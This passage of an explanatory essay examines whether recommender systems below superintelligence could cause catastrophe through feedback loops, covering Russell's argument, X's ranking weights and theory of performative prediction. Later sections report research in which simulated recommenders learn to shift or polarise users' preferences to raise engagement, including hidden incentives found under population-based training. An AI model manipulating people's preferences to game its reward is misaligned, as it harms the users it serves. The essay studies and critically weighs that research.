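# Whether AI below superintelligence could cause catastrophe through feedback loops with society

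## What is claimed, and the steps it depends on

Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. A smaller number of writers argue that much weaker systems could also endanger civilisation. On this view, the danger comes from a feedback loop in which AI systems choose or write what billions of people read and watch, and people's reactions shape what the systems do next.

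The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an often-repeated version of the claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of machines more capable than people. His example is the algorithms that select content on social media, which "aren't particularly intelligent" but directly influence billions of people. Their designers typically set them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell says that changing a user's preferences to make the user more predictable achieves this better than just learning what the user likes, because predictable users click more reliably and bring in more revenue. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. Among the consequences he lists are the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract that underpins democracies, and potentially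 the end of the European Union and NATO, though he acknowledges that some people also contributed.

Russell's passage, about a page long, makes a technical claim about how ranking software learns and a historical claim about why politics changed in the 2010s. The two claims need different evidence, and the historical one could be true even if the technical one is false. Russell attaches an endnote to the mechanism but not to the list of consequences. He uses the story to lead up to a larger worry about what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

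### Terms

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Facebook's news feed and the YouTube homepage are standard examples. Engagement means measured responses such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time, and engagement ranking orders a feed by predicted engagement, where a chronological feed goes by time of posting. *Shape Your Feed* (2026), a paper on adding language models to feeds, gives the general form of the industrial systems now in use:

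$$\hat{y}_{u,v} = f_{\theta}(v, \mathcal{H}_u, \mathcal{E})$$

Here $\hat{y}_{u,v}$ is the estimated probability that user $u$ will engage with item $v$, for instance by clicking or lingering on it. The function $f$, with settings $\theta$ learned in training, computes that probability from the item, the user's recorded past behaviour $\mathcal{H}_u$ and the current context $\mathcal{E}$. The formula has no term for whether the item is true, whether the user would endorse the choice on reflection, or what happens to anyone else.

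The user's record is also partly a product of earlier rankings, since people can only click on what the feed has shown them. This is a socio-technical feedback loop, a cycle in which a system changes what people do, and what they do changes the system's next output. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field-experiment paper, describes the recommender's loop in these terms, with user behaviour returning to the model as training data for the next update. Such loops do not always grow without limit. Whether they do depends on the loop gain, which is the share of a change that passes on to the next round. With a gain of one half, an initial change of 10 units adds 5 more, then 2.5, and the total levels off at 20. With a gain of 1 or more, the total keeps growing.

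Two kinds of polarisation are easy to confuse. Ideological polarisation is the distance between the policy views of opposing groups. Affective polarisation is the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and their warmth towards the other. Someone who rates their own party at 80 out of 100 and the rival party at 20 has a gap of 60. Voters can move closer together on taxation while coming to dislike each other more, so a finding of no change in policy views doesn't show whether hostility has changed.

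The harms discussed here have three levels of severity. National breakdown is mass violence, civil war or the collapse of democratic government within one country. A global catastrophe is death or damage that affects a large part of humanity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Most of Russell's list falls in the first level. A return of fascism in several countries would be terrible, but it would not be a global catastrophe unless it led to further harm.

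AI "below superintelligence" ranges from narrow ranking software, which only scores items, to the generative models of 2026, which write text on request, hold long conversations and, in some products, remember earlier ones. The two are beginning to merge. *Shape Your Feed*, for example, proposes a system that lets people tell a feed in ordinary words what they want more or less of. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) hypothesizes that conversational systems may strengthen the feedback loop, since they can compose a reply to a person's latest objection, while a feed can only pick from existing posts. Conversational systems could also weaken the loop, because a system that understands what people say they want has less need to guess from their clicks.

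### Why scale might stand in for intelligence

Russell told the Guardian that a machine can pose a serious risk without beating humans at everything, and that social media had already shown this (Davis, 2021, *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*). A click-predictor has no plan and no model of politics. Yet Russell made a stronger claim in his BBC Reith Lectures, where the New Statesman quotes him as saying that content algorithms have more power over people's "cognitive intake than any dictator in human history".

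Part of the case rests on the reach of recommender systems. People spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017, more than a billion a day on YouTube in 2019, and 140 million a day on Netflix in 2017, according to company figures collected in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, 2019), an essay for people choosing which global problems to work on. At that scale, an effect too small to notice in any one person could still influence millions. A bias in one company's ranking objective also reaches all its users together, whereas the different biases of a thousand newspaper editors partly cancel out.

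Speed adds to this, because a platform can change its ranking model and observe the response quickly, while courts, legislatures and social habits take years to adjust. The algorithm is also only part of what does the optimising. Vendrov and Nixon point out that thousands of engineers and a significant fraction of the world's computing power are devoted to raising these metrics. Computing's *Social media* reports that Russell made the same point jokingly in the Reith Lectures, saying that corporations protect the algorithms, which cannot protect themselves.

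Vendrov and Nixon open with a claim from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning group, that people watch for the day technology surpasses human capability and overlook an earlier threshold, where it "exceeds human vulnerabilities". Exploiting a person's weakness for outrage or flattery may take far less skill than outthinking that person.

All of this is reasonable, but scale only multiplies whatever effect is there. If the average effect of a feed on political hostility is close to zero, two billion users do not make it large. An average can also hide a badly affected minority, as Li and colleagues note, and a minority may be enough for violence. Reach shows that an effect would matter if it existed, but not whether it exists or in which direction it runs.

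### The five links

To get from a ranked feed to a global catastrophe, the argument has to pass through five steps.

1. The feed learns from behaviour that it has itself shaped.
2. It rewards divisive content, so that users see more of it and writers have a reason to produce more.
3. This changes attitudes across a population, and not only among the heavy users who were looking for such content anyway.
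4. The changed population loses peace or working institutions.
5. That loss leads to global catastrophe.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of each link, given that the earlier links hold. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance. At 50% each, it would have about a 3% chance. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real probabilities, but they show why someone can find each step plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely.

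Two things complicate this calculation. First, each link can hold to a greater or lesser degree. A feed may well shift attitudes without shifting them enough to make a country collapse. Second, the later links also affect the first, because an angrier population clicks on angrier posts. A small effect in the first month could therefore grow or fade, depending on how strongly the loop amplifies it.

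Cause and effect are also hard to separate in a feedback loop. Li and colleagues give the example of a person who grows more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. The same difficulty arises when a country's politics turn bitter as its citizens take up social media. Economic shocks and the conduct of party leaders can also make politics bitter, so the two changes happening together does not show that social media caused the bitterness.

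The fifth link can take two forms. The breakdown can cause the catastrophe directly, for example when civil war in a nuclear-armed state ends in the use of nuclear weapons. The feed can also be a risk factor, making a catastrophe from another source more likely or harder to survive. For example, a government that half the population distrusts may fail to organise vaccination in a severe pandemic that a more united country would have contained. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) develops a related idea called accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until a further shock breaks it.

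The risk-factor form of the claim requires much less to be true. Suppose that online hostility raised the chance of a catastrophic war in some decade from 1% to 1.1%. Given the stakes, that increase would deserve attention, but it wouldn't imply that social media will destroy civilisation. It would also be nearly impossible to detect, which makes this weaker claim harder to test, though easier to believe.

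### A strong version and a weak one

In the strong version of the argument, which is Russell's, the system learns to change people because doing so increases its reward. The result is called preference shift, meaning a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them. In the weak version, the system only predicts clicks from users' existing tastes. It shows provocative posts because people click on them, and any effect on users is a by-product.

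A moderate user might click on 3 political posts in 10, but would click on 5 in 10 if she became a committed partisan. A system of the strong kind would show her some posts she is unlikely to click on today, because they make her more likely to become a partisan who clicks more later. A system of the weak kind would show her the posts she is most likely to click on now, though she might become a partisan under either system.

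The main text of Russell's book describes what "the algorithm" does, but his endnote makes the strong claim depend on which algorithm the company runs. He writes that a simple supervised learning algorithm, which fits its predictions to past records, may not have the effect unless the company also uses A/B testing, trying different versions on different users and keeping the one that performs best. He expects the effect from bandit algorithms, which try out options and shift towards those that work best, and from reinforcement learning, which adjusts actions to increase reward over time. He adds that even these methods need some representation of the user's state, which can be as simple as the history of past interactions.

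In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a question posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021) accepted Russell's claim that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users to make them more predictable, but doubted that the systems of the day were already doing so. Changing people is hard, zdgroff argued, so any gain from making them more predictable would probably be obscured by noise and by the gain from serving their existing tastes, which is much easier to get. The post also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them information, since showing someone a new channel that they turn out to enjoy changes what they watch without changing what they want.

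The two versions call for different remedies. If the strong version is right, a company could remove much of the danger by changing how its system learns, for instance by preventing it from giving up clicks now to get more later. That would not fix the problem the weak version describes, which is ranking by engagement at all. The danger in the strong version also grows as systems become more capable, which is why Russell finds it alarming. Even good evidence against the strong version would not refute the weak one.

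### Vendrov, Nixon and Shah

In a 2019 essay, Vendrov and Nixon described popular recommender systems as extremely addictive software whose side effects included harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. They wanted systems that served what users would choose if they had more information and more time to think. The essay prompted one of the more useful early exchanges about whether there was a problem to solve.

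Their main argument, however, was that work on recommenders would help with the larger task of aligning artificial general intelligence with human values, since both need machines that learn what people want and withstand hostile manipulation. To estimate direct harm, they put total use at 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years a year, and guessed that better systems would make that time 1% better, which gives a loss of a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. The estimate did not involve politics, and the essay mentions social stability only as a still more speculative benefit.

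Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, checked the four sources cited for the sentence on side effects. He dismissed two as unreliable because they were news articles. The third seemed to be a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and he did not see how it was relevant to harm to relationships. The fourth was about phones and cognitive capacity, and he asked why recommender systems should be blamed when the cause could just as easily be email. He said he was not convinced that there was a major problem, or that there wasn't one.

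He concluded that without a definite problem to fix, nobody can tell whether a given change to systems of this size will help or hurt. For example, he suggested that if a company let people search its feed in natural language, they might use the search to collect evidence that the other side is terrible, and polarisation could rise well above what the old algorithm produced.

Vendrov conceded in reply that he had come to see the case for specific harms as "quite weak and speculative", and that he should have marked his uncertainty and given the claim less prominence. An update to the essay dated 18 October 2021 repeats the concession and adds that the main argument does not strongly depend on the claim. That is fair, since the main argument rested on the benefits for AI alignment. But the essay is still weak support for the claim that feeds damage societies.

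Shah and Vendrov also disagreed about whether recommender systems plan deliberately, and did not settle the question. Shah held that the core of the alignment problem is a system that acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations, and that recommenders do not do this. Vendrov answered that a small but growing fraction of them used reinforcement learning and could carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. Shah thought most reinforcement learning systems were better understood as repeating what had worked in the past, with possible exceptions among the very largest, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. If Shah was right, a feed could still do harm by the weak route, but it would not be steering anyone's preferences on purpose.

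## How a feed ranked by engagement learns from behaviour it has shaped

### One cycle

When someone opens a feed, the platform has no time to score every post, so a fast, rough first step cuts them to a few hundred candidates, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or otherwise engage with each candidate. The platform combines these estimates into one score for each post, puts the highest-scoring posts at the top and records what the user does. Those records become training data for the next version of the model.

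The score is usually some form of weighted sum:

$$S(u,v) = \sum_{a} w_a\,\hat{p}_a(u,v)$$

Here $\hat{p}_a(u,v)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ will respond to post $v$ in way $a$, such as by replying, and $w_a$ is the weight on that kind of response. A trained model estimates the probabilities, and people at the company typically set the weights.

Take two invented posts. A calm one has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. A divisive one has a 0.06 chance of a like and a 0.04 chance of a reply. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, the calm post scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and the divisive post scores 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46. The divisive post goes first, although fewer people like it. Nobody at the company needs to have wanted this. It happens at any reply weight above about 1.3. (Real response rates are much lower. Narayanan puts the chance that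 a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms.)

Now suppose that 1,000 people open the feed. All of them see the divisive post at the top, and 100 scroll far enough to see the calm one. The log then holds about 60 likes and 40 replies for the divisive post, against 10 likes and 1 reply for the calm one. A system that only counted likes would give the divisive post six times the calm post's score. A company that also records who saw each post can divide by the number of viewers and get the right rates, but its estimate of the calm post's reply rate rests on a single reply. More than a third of the time, 100 such viewers would leave no reply at all, and the retrained model might then give similar posts a near-zero chance of a reply. Fewer people would see those posts, so the mistake would take longer to correct. Position also distorts the log, because people pay more attention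 to posts near the top.

Suppose instead that weeks of divisive posts change the users themselves, making them more willing to argue, so that the chance of a reply rises from 0.04 to 0.05. The retrained model correctly predicts 0.05, and the divisive post's score rises to 0.56. Such posts now outrank some that would have ranked above them before, so users see more divisive posts and may become even more willing to argue. If each further rise is half the size of the last, the chance of a reply levels off at 0.06 and the score at 0.66. Measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal this change, because after each retraining the model correctly predicts behaviour that it has helped to produce.

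Retraining changes the feed for everyone, but part of the cycle happens without it, because a user's recent behaviour is also an input to the model. X, formerly Twitter, bases its guesses about a user's interests on the last 128 posts the user engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. An evening of arguing can therefore change that user's feed fairly quickly.

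### Models of the loop

Training on such logs can do damage even if users' tastes never change, as Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt showed in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). They simulated 100 users with fixed preferences who knew nearly all of an item's value to them in advance. Each user picked one item per round, with a bias towards the top of the list. In one set of runs, the recommender trained only once, after 50 rounds. In another, it retrained in each of 90 rounds on everything logged so far.

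Chaney and colleagues then compared the overlap in similar users' choices with the overlap under a recommender that had perfect information about everyone's tastes. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above this ideal level and then drifted back. With repeated retraining, the excess kept growing without benefiting users. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to those of similar users. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a small example of the same error, in which a film recommender trained on its own logs wrongly identifies two users as having the same tastes, while one that recommends at random does not.

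This supports the first step in the argument but does not fit well with an account of polarisation. Chaney and colleagues found that randomly paired users also became more alike in their choices, so the whole simulated population converged, whereas a polarising feed would have to drive two groups apart.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let preferences move. Their model has a single user, whose interest in each item is a number, and the items do not affect one another. They call the loop degenerate when interest can stray without limit from where it began. In the simplest version, interest in an item that the system keeps showing follows

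$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

where $\mu_t$ is interest in round $t$, $b$ is a constant push, and $k$ sets how strongly interest feeds on itself. The factor $1+k$ is the loop gain. Interest settles whenever $k$ lies between −2 and 0, and runs away when $k$ is above 0.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that interest degenerates under what they call very mild conditions when the model includes randomness. This result uses their weaker definition of degeneration, which can include a user whose interest nearly always returns to normal, because over unlimited time even rare random fluctuations will push it past any bound. Their theorem for the stronger kind, in which interest leaves and never comes back, assumes a steady average push outwards, and it is disputed whether real users experience one.

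The simulations by Jiang and colleagues assume that what users are shown changes their interests. With 100 items and five shown at a time, the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items under every recommender except one that chose at random. This happened faster with a recommender that had perfect knowledge of the user's interests than with those that learned by trial and error. Even random recommendations led to degeneration, though slowly, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that a recommender can only speed up or slow down a process that depends on the user's own psychology.

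The best remedies they found were continual random exploration and a pool of items that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no single item has to be shown endlessly. Social media's constant supply of new posts doesn't necessarily meet the second condition, because an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, and new posts don't help much if they are all about the same feud.

A more general theory covers any prediction that changes what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that judges an applicant risky and charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that the world produces once a model with settings $\theta$ is in use, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the model's error on a data point $Z$. Each retraining picks the settings with the least average error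 on the data that the previous settings produced. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already fits the data that it brings about:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

In one of their examples, with invented numbers added, a model predicts a 70% chance of some event, and the prediction itself raises the true chance to 74%. After retraining, the model predicts 74%, which raises the true chance to 74.8%. Each correction is a fifth of the one before, so the predictions approach 75%.

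Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable point if people react weakly enough to changes in the model. The condition is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change. Each retraining shrinks the gap between two models to at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ of its former size, so that ratio is a ceiling on the loop gain.

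If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle on one model. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model flips between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A traffic app would behave like this if drivers filled every road it forecast to be clear and avoided every road it forecast to be busy.

None of this applies neatly to a real feed. The error of a large neural network does not generally have the simple bowl shape that the theorem requires, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, repeats that convergence is not guaranteed without that shape. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) works around this by tracking changes in the network's predictions rather than in its internal settings. The lack of a guarantee isn't evidence that a feed will run away. The theory also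 assumes that a model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it, but a user whom one ranking has made angrier may stay angry after the company withdraws it.

A stable model can still be harmful, for example when it accurately predicts the clicks of people it has embittered. Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable model generally differs from the one with the least error once the model's own influence on people is counted. A system may therefore still be able to reduce its error by deliberately steering people, as in Russell's strong version.

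### How X ranks posts in 2026

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X says its system draws posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, then ranks them all with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The transformer is adapted from the published code of the language model Grok-1. It outputs a set of engagement probabilities for each post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of them, as in the formula above. X added components for content understanding in May 2026 (X, 2026).

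On 13 August 2026 the company published the working weights, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The system makes about sixty predictions for each post, by the count in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the code with the help of AI. That post and Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* give these weights among others:

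| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Block | −31 |
| "Not interested" | −43 |
| Mute | −59 |
| Report | −234 |

These weights multiply predicted probabilities, so the popular claim that one actual report cancels 468 likes is a misreading. A rare response such as a report needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

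The ratio of replies to likes is 10 to 1, the same as in the invented example. With X's weights, the calm post would score 0.10 and the divisive one 0.23. The negative weights could easily reverse that order. If the model gave the divisive post a 1 in 1,800 chance of a report from this user, and the calm post none, the lead would disappear. The published weights therefore aren't enough to determine whether X favours divisive posts, because that also depends on the probabilities the model assigns. This is one reason researchers audit what feeds show.

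John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget before the August release that the published code was a "redacted" version of the algorithm. Kumari, citing TechCrunch, reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. X still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules.

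The weights also keep changing. Mick, an X user who uses an AI model to read each release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 in a later release.

Other large platforms have worked in broadly similar ways, and Narayanan thought the similarities far outweighed the differences. He reported in 2023 that YouTube ranked by expected watch time, and that TikTok appeared to combine likes, comments and play time. Facebook used a weighted sum that it called "meaningful social interactions", in which a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like in 2018. Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight on comments high.

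### What interrupts the loop

X adjusts its ranking of posts after computing the weighted sum. The adjustments that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes include some of the remedies that the theory recommends.

One is exploration. X can lift one little-seen post, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to about the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. This produces data on posts that the ranking would otherwise have buried, as it buried the calm post with a single reply. But exploration fills only one of the feed's 35 places, and only small accounts are eligible, so it would not lift a calm post from a large newspaper.

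X also limits repetition. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and no further post by that author keeps less than 25%. Posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow keep 75%. A later step favours varied posts over near-duplicates. The limit on authors still allows a feed to show angry posts about the same subject from 35 different people. How much the variety step helps depends on which posts the system treats as similar.

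For original posts between people who follow each other, X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. The calm post would then score 0.25 if it came from a friend, compared with about 0.17 for the divisive post from a stranger. The divisive post would score 0.83 if it came from a friend, so the rule favours friends' posts whether they are calm or divisive.

Users can also correct the feed by muting accounts or marking posts as uninteresting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* argues that the high weight on negative feedback in the code Twitter released in 2023 was good because it let people improve their feeds with a little effort. This helps users who dislike what they see, but those who enjoy quarrels have no reason to give negative feedback on them.

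A more direct remedy is to stop rewarding the response that causes the problem. Mick describes how X labels posts that push people to reply, and a rule that gives labelled posts no credit for predicted replies. If the divisive post in the original example were labelled, its score would fall from 0.46 to 0.06, below the calm post's 0.20. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because the last switch is missing from the public code.

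Researchers have also proposed correcting the log, for instance by giving more weight to responses to items that the system rarely showed. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could both make users better off and reduce sameness. Such corrections address misleading data but not real changes in users, so once users have become more willing to argue, a corrected log will still show that.

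Companies also have a commercial reason to limit how far they correct a feed. Narayanan describes how Facebook used surveys to train a model that recognised posts users thought "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version.

### How far the algorithm is to blame

Narayanan argues that Twitter's algorithm and its users produce negativity together, so he won't choose between "the Twitter algorithm rewards negativity" and "people on Twitter are too negative". In his view, researchers are not close to being able to observe and explain the loops between the two. In the invented example, the divisive post likewise comes first only because of both people's behaviour (the 0.04 chance of a reply) and the company's decision (the weight of 10).

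Posts can also spread without any ranking. Until 2016, Twitter showed people what the accounts they followed had posted or reshared, in chronological order, and resharing was enough for a post to go viral. Narayanan points out that chronological feeds also give more reach to people who already have it. Switching off engagement ranking would therefore remove one feedback loop but leave others in place.

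Narayanan traces many of the familiar problems of social media fairly directly to companies' decision to optimise for engagement, and he thinks other kinds of ranking are possible. But he doubts that engineers can control the effects of the few weights they adjust, or that their usual A/B tests would reveal the worst effects. Such a test works only if one user's behaviour doesn't affect another's. If a feed made a whole country's politics more bitter, the comparison group would be affected too, so the test could miss the change.

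## Whether ranking systems learn to change what people want

### Short and long horizons

The strong version of Russell's argument depends on how far ahead a ranking system's objective looks. Reinforcement learning usually expresses this with a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later responses count. The system searches for the policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing what to show, that maximises

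$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the engagement at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. When $\gamma$ is 0, only the first response counts, so the system ranks for the next click. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, a click next week is worth almost as much as a click now.

In an invented example, a platform can spend ten days showing a user either familiar content, which has a 0.5 chance of a click each day, or content that gradually changes what she wants. The second kind has a 0.3 chance of a click on each of the first three days and a 0.8 chance on each of the other seven. Without discounting, the familiar content earns 5 expected clicks and the content that changes her earns 0.9 + 5.6 = 6.5, so a system that maximizes total clicks picks the second. A system that maximizes only the current day's clicks picks the familiar content, because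 0.5 is more than 0.3. Her wants therefore never change, and the system faces the same choice every day. With discounting, the content that changes her earns more only if the daily discount factor is above about 0.76. At 0.5, the familiar content is worth 1.00 discounted clicks and the other 0.72.

A short-sighted system can still change people by accident. It would also show the content that shifts the user's preferences if that content had a 0.6 chance of a click on the first day. But Russell's mechanism requires a system to accept fewer clicks now in order to change the user and get more clicks later, and a short-sighted system would not do that.

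### Incentives hidden from the learner

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed in very small experiments that setting $\gamma$ to 0 is not always enough to make a system short-sighted. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the data it later receives, as when a recommender alters users' interests or drives some users away. A system has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would improve its score. The paper calls the incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

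One experiment offers a learner two actions. The delayed-reward action loses half a point in the current round and adds a full point in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should avoid it, and ordinary learners nearly always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often took the delayed-reward action. Each learner still counted only the current round, but those that happened to take this action tended to score better over time, so population-based training copied them. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, took the delayed-reward action in three of five runs even without population-based training, because its current action was correlated with its previous one.

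They also built a toy news feed with simulated users. Showing an article always raised a user's interest in similar articles, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also shifted users' interests further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, it caused extra shift only among those that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so the result concerns only how the training method changes the size of the drift. They proposed rotating learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from the changes it made. This worked in the small tasks but not in the news feed.

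This gives some support to Russell's endnote about A/B testing. If a company runs several versions of a short-sighted ranker for a month and keeps the one with the best retention, it is selecting over a longer period than the ranker optimizes for. A version that happened to make users more responsive could win without anyone knowing why. The selection would probably be weak, though, because a company usually compares far fewer versions than an automated search does.

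### Simulated users who can be changed

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study user tampering, a strategy in which a recommender system earns reward by changing users' interests. The system never observes these interests directly, but its recommendations can alter them, and they affect later clicks. To test for user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans compare the policy a system learns with the one the same training would produce if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies differ in any situation, the system is exploiting user tampering.

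In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five simulated users, called "strong left", starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a post from either of the other two sources. Seeing posts from the opposing side raises a partisan user's chance of clicking on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 0.75. The researchers based this rule loosely on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

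The system learned a strategy with three phases. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying whether the user was left-wing or right-wing, the second quarter showing mostly posts from the opposite side, and the second half showing posts from the user's own side. It could not polarise the centrist user, so it simply showed posts that suited that user. It also used the three-phase strategy on types of user that were not in its training.

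Each right-wing post shown to the strong left user reduces expected clicks by about 0.3, so seven reduce them by about 2.1. For the strategy to recover those clicks over the last 15 posts, the chance of a click on left-wing posts has to rise by at least 0.14, from 0.40 to 0.54. The simulation allows such a rise, but nobody has shown that seven unwelcome posts would have that effect on a real person.

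A crude policy that recommended the first ten posts at random and then stuck with the best source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy even though a policy not aimed at tampering did about as well. The result also suggests that tampering gained little even where the researchers had made it possible.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, comes closest to his original claim. Its simulated users drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users whose preferences fall in either of two parts of the possible range choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume that some preferences make people more predictable, and test how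 a recommender responds.

The researchers scored each system by how well the items users chose matched three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

| System | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
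| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted system got the most engagement, but from items that had no value to the same users when judged by their starting preferences. The short-sighted system also shifted users' preferences, though less. The third system's reward gave equal weight to all three scores, which prevented most of the damage but reduced engagement by 30% compared with the long-sighted system. The paper describes that loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

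Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to forecast preference shifts from a log of past choices. In principle, a company could do the same with its own logs before it released a new ranker, but it is hard to choose what to compare the forecast with. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal similar in spirit, would cap both the total shift and the shift in any single step, each measured against a baseline. A feed of random posts could be the baseline, but it isn't obvious that the preferences people would develop from seeing random posts are more truly their own.

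All of these results come from simulated users. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be advantageous, and that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". But CITRIS, a University of California research centre, publicised the study as revealing that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", without mentioning that the users were simulated.

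### What platforms run

For Russell's mechanism to work on a real platform, the objective has to count later engagement, the system's choices have to change what users want, and users whose wants have changed have to engage more. Training also has to link that increase in engagement to the choices that caused it.

Some companies optimise for later engagement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls Facebook's Horizon platform the clearest public account of reinforcement learning in production. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook had been filtering push notifications with models that predicted clicks and other interactions. For some notifications, Facebook replaced these models with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each available action, in this case sending or dropping the notification. The system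 received a reward for activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification sent, and it was retrained daily on the results of its own decisions. A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages was trained on several weeks of data with discounted rewards.

Both systems increased activity, and both would have been rewarded for making people more responsive. But Gauci and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's preferences changed. A system that can only send or drop a notification might make checking the phone more habitual, but it has much less scope to change someone's politics than a feed that picks from hundreds of posts. The notification system's gains might also have come from something more ordinary, such as learning when another notification would annoy people.

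Some feeds also optimize for more than the next click. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube switched from click-through to watch time and session length around 2011–2012, so Russell's description of the typical objective was already out of date for one of the largest platforms when he published it. Session length covers a longer period than a click, but only until the end of the visit. On X, the published weights described earlier apply to predicted responses to the post being ranked, so the score itself seems to cover only the short term.

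Recent tests on real users show what longer horizons gain. *RecoMind* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with a policy that looked one step ahead, on a video platform with 40 million users. Users watched 8.85% more videos, and views of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. That system planned only within a single session. Over longer periods the gains have been much smaller:

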